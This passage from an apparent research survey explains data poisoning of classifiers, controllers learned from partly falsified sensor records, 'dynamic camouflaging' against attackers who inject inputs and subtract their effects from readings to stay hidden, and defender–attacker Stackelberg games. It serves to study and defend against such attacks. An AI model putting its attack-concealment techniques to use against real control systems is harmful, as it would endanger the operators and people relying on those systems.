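The unavoidable excess error scales with the square root of the poisoned share, so cutting that share by a factor of 100 cuts the error only by a factor of 10. If some available classifier makes no mistakes on clean data, the best achievable error is much smaller, of order dε. More data alone doesn't remove the problem, because Chornomaz and colleagues show that, for every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which an attacker can force this much excess error at infinitely many dataset sizes.

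They also give a learner that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It picks a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the classifier's training error rises. This technique is related to differential privacy. Randomness is essential because earlier work showed that an attacker can push a deterministic learner's error close to 1 by poisoning a small share of the training data. These are worst-case results for an attacker who knows the test item in advance, so an ordinary classifier may lose much less accuracy.

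### Data that cannot strengthen a guarantee

The defender is worse off if the attacker can alter some records without limit. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) study a controller that predicts a linear system's behaviour directly from recorded inputs and outputs, then plans several steps ahead. The operator keeps the inputs and some outputs in protected storage, but an attacker can rewrite all the other outputs.

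For example, suppose a sensor's unprotected record contains the values 1, 2 and 3. The sensor may have produced those values, or an attacker may have halved original values of 2, 4 and 6. No test on the stored data can distinguish these cases. An attacker could have caused any disagreement between a candidate system and the unprotected records, so those records never rule out a system that fits the protected data.

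A controller with a worst-case guarantee has to work for every system that fits the data. Unprotected records don't change that set of systems, so a designer who wants the best guarantee can ignore them. This holds even if the designer knows that the attacker altered only a few sensors' records. The stored data also can't guarantee that an unprotected output stays within a hard safety limit, so Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting the records of every output that has such a limit.

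The result depends on the attacker being able to change stored values by any amount. If the defender knew that no stored value had changed by more than 0.1, they could again use the unprotected records to rule out some systems.

New measurements can also make altered records usable again. Shinohara and colleagues' controller starts with only the protected data and adds small random changes to the control inputs to get more information about the system's dynamics from its responses. It uses these responses to learn how to calculate the unprotected outputs from recent inputs and protected outputs. It then reconstructs the altered records, except for a short initial stretch, and switches to using all the data. The new measurements must be clean, and the protected outputs must be sufficient to determine the system's state. Until the switch, the controller doesn't enforce the safety limits on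 unprotected outputs.

### Hiding the dynamics

A defender can also withhold knowledge from the attacker. *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (Mukherjee and Adetola, 2021) describes an engineer who learns a linear quadratic regulator by trying out different inputs on an unknown system. An attacker records the same experiments and estimates the dynamics. The attacker later adds harmful inputs and subtracts their predicted effects from the sensor readings, so the operator sees nothing unusual.

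Dynamic camouflaging adds a secret feedback signal inside the system during the experiments. The engineer records the signal and can correct for it, but the attacker mistakes its effect for part of the system.

For example, suppose the real dynamics are s(t+1) = 0.8s(t) + a(t) and the secret signal is −0.3s(t), so the attacker observes s(t+1) = 0.5s(t) + a(t). Later, with the signal switched off, the attacker adds 1 to every input. If the controller's own inputs don't change, this shifts the state by 1, 1.8 and 2.44 over three steps. To hide the shift, the attacker subtracts 1, 1.5 and 1.75 from the sensor readings. The readings are off by 0, 0.3 and 0.69, and the error approaches 3, so the operator has a chance to notice the attack.

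In a simulated network of six agents, the engineer learned the same controller with and without camouflage, but the attack was visible only with camouflage. Camouflage requires more measurements, because the calculation has 93 unknowns instead of 57. In a simulated power grid, a few of the learned controller's coefficients were off by 2% to 3%.

The six-agent test probably exaggerates how visible the attack would be. Mukherjee and Adetola gave the attacker a model with an error of about 0.61 instead of having it estimate the dynamics from data, but the camouflage never changes the dynamics by more than about 0.43. The defence also requires an internal channel that the attacker can't observe. An attacker who suspected camouflage could keep watching after the experiments ended, although they would learn less about the dynamics from a system in normal operation.

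### A defender who responds

A control problem that leaves out the defender's response can overstate the harm from an attack. Suppose an agent can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 6, and an attacker can reduce the short route to −20 but the long one only to 5. If the analysis assumes that the agent always takes the short route, the predicted score under the best attack is −20. An agent that expects the attack takes the long route and gets 5.

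McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a Stackelberg game in which the defender leads by committing to a policy, and the attacker responds with the best attack on it. Finding that attack means solving the decision process described earlier for a fixed victim, so the one-sided control problem is still needed as the inner part of the game.

The game becomes a sequence of turns in which the defender may not know the true state. If both sides know the state and have opposite goals, dynamic programming can solve the game by working backwards, taking the minimum at the attacker's turns and the maximum at the defender's. In the route example, the attacker's turns give −20 and 5, and the defender picks 5. If the attacker can falsify observations, the same observation may come from several states. The defender can't then solve each state separately, because it must choose one response for all of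 them.

McMahan and colleagues show that finding the best defence is NP-hard in general. In many cases, though, a defender can compute the best memoryless policy in polynomial time. Even the best defence lowers the agent's score when nobody attacks. The cautious agent in the example then gets 6 points instead of 10.

These results apply to victims that have finished learning. For a victim that is still learning, the defender can use a certificate to choose the learning rate η and regularisation strength λ before the attacker acts. This takes less computation than solving the game, because the defender uses the certificate's bound instead of computing the attacker's best response. If the bound is loose, the defender may choose a slower or more heavily regularised learner than the real threat requires.
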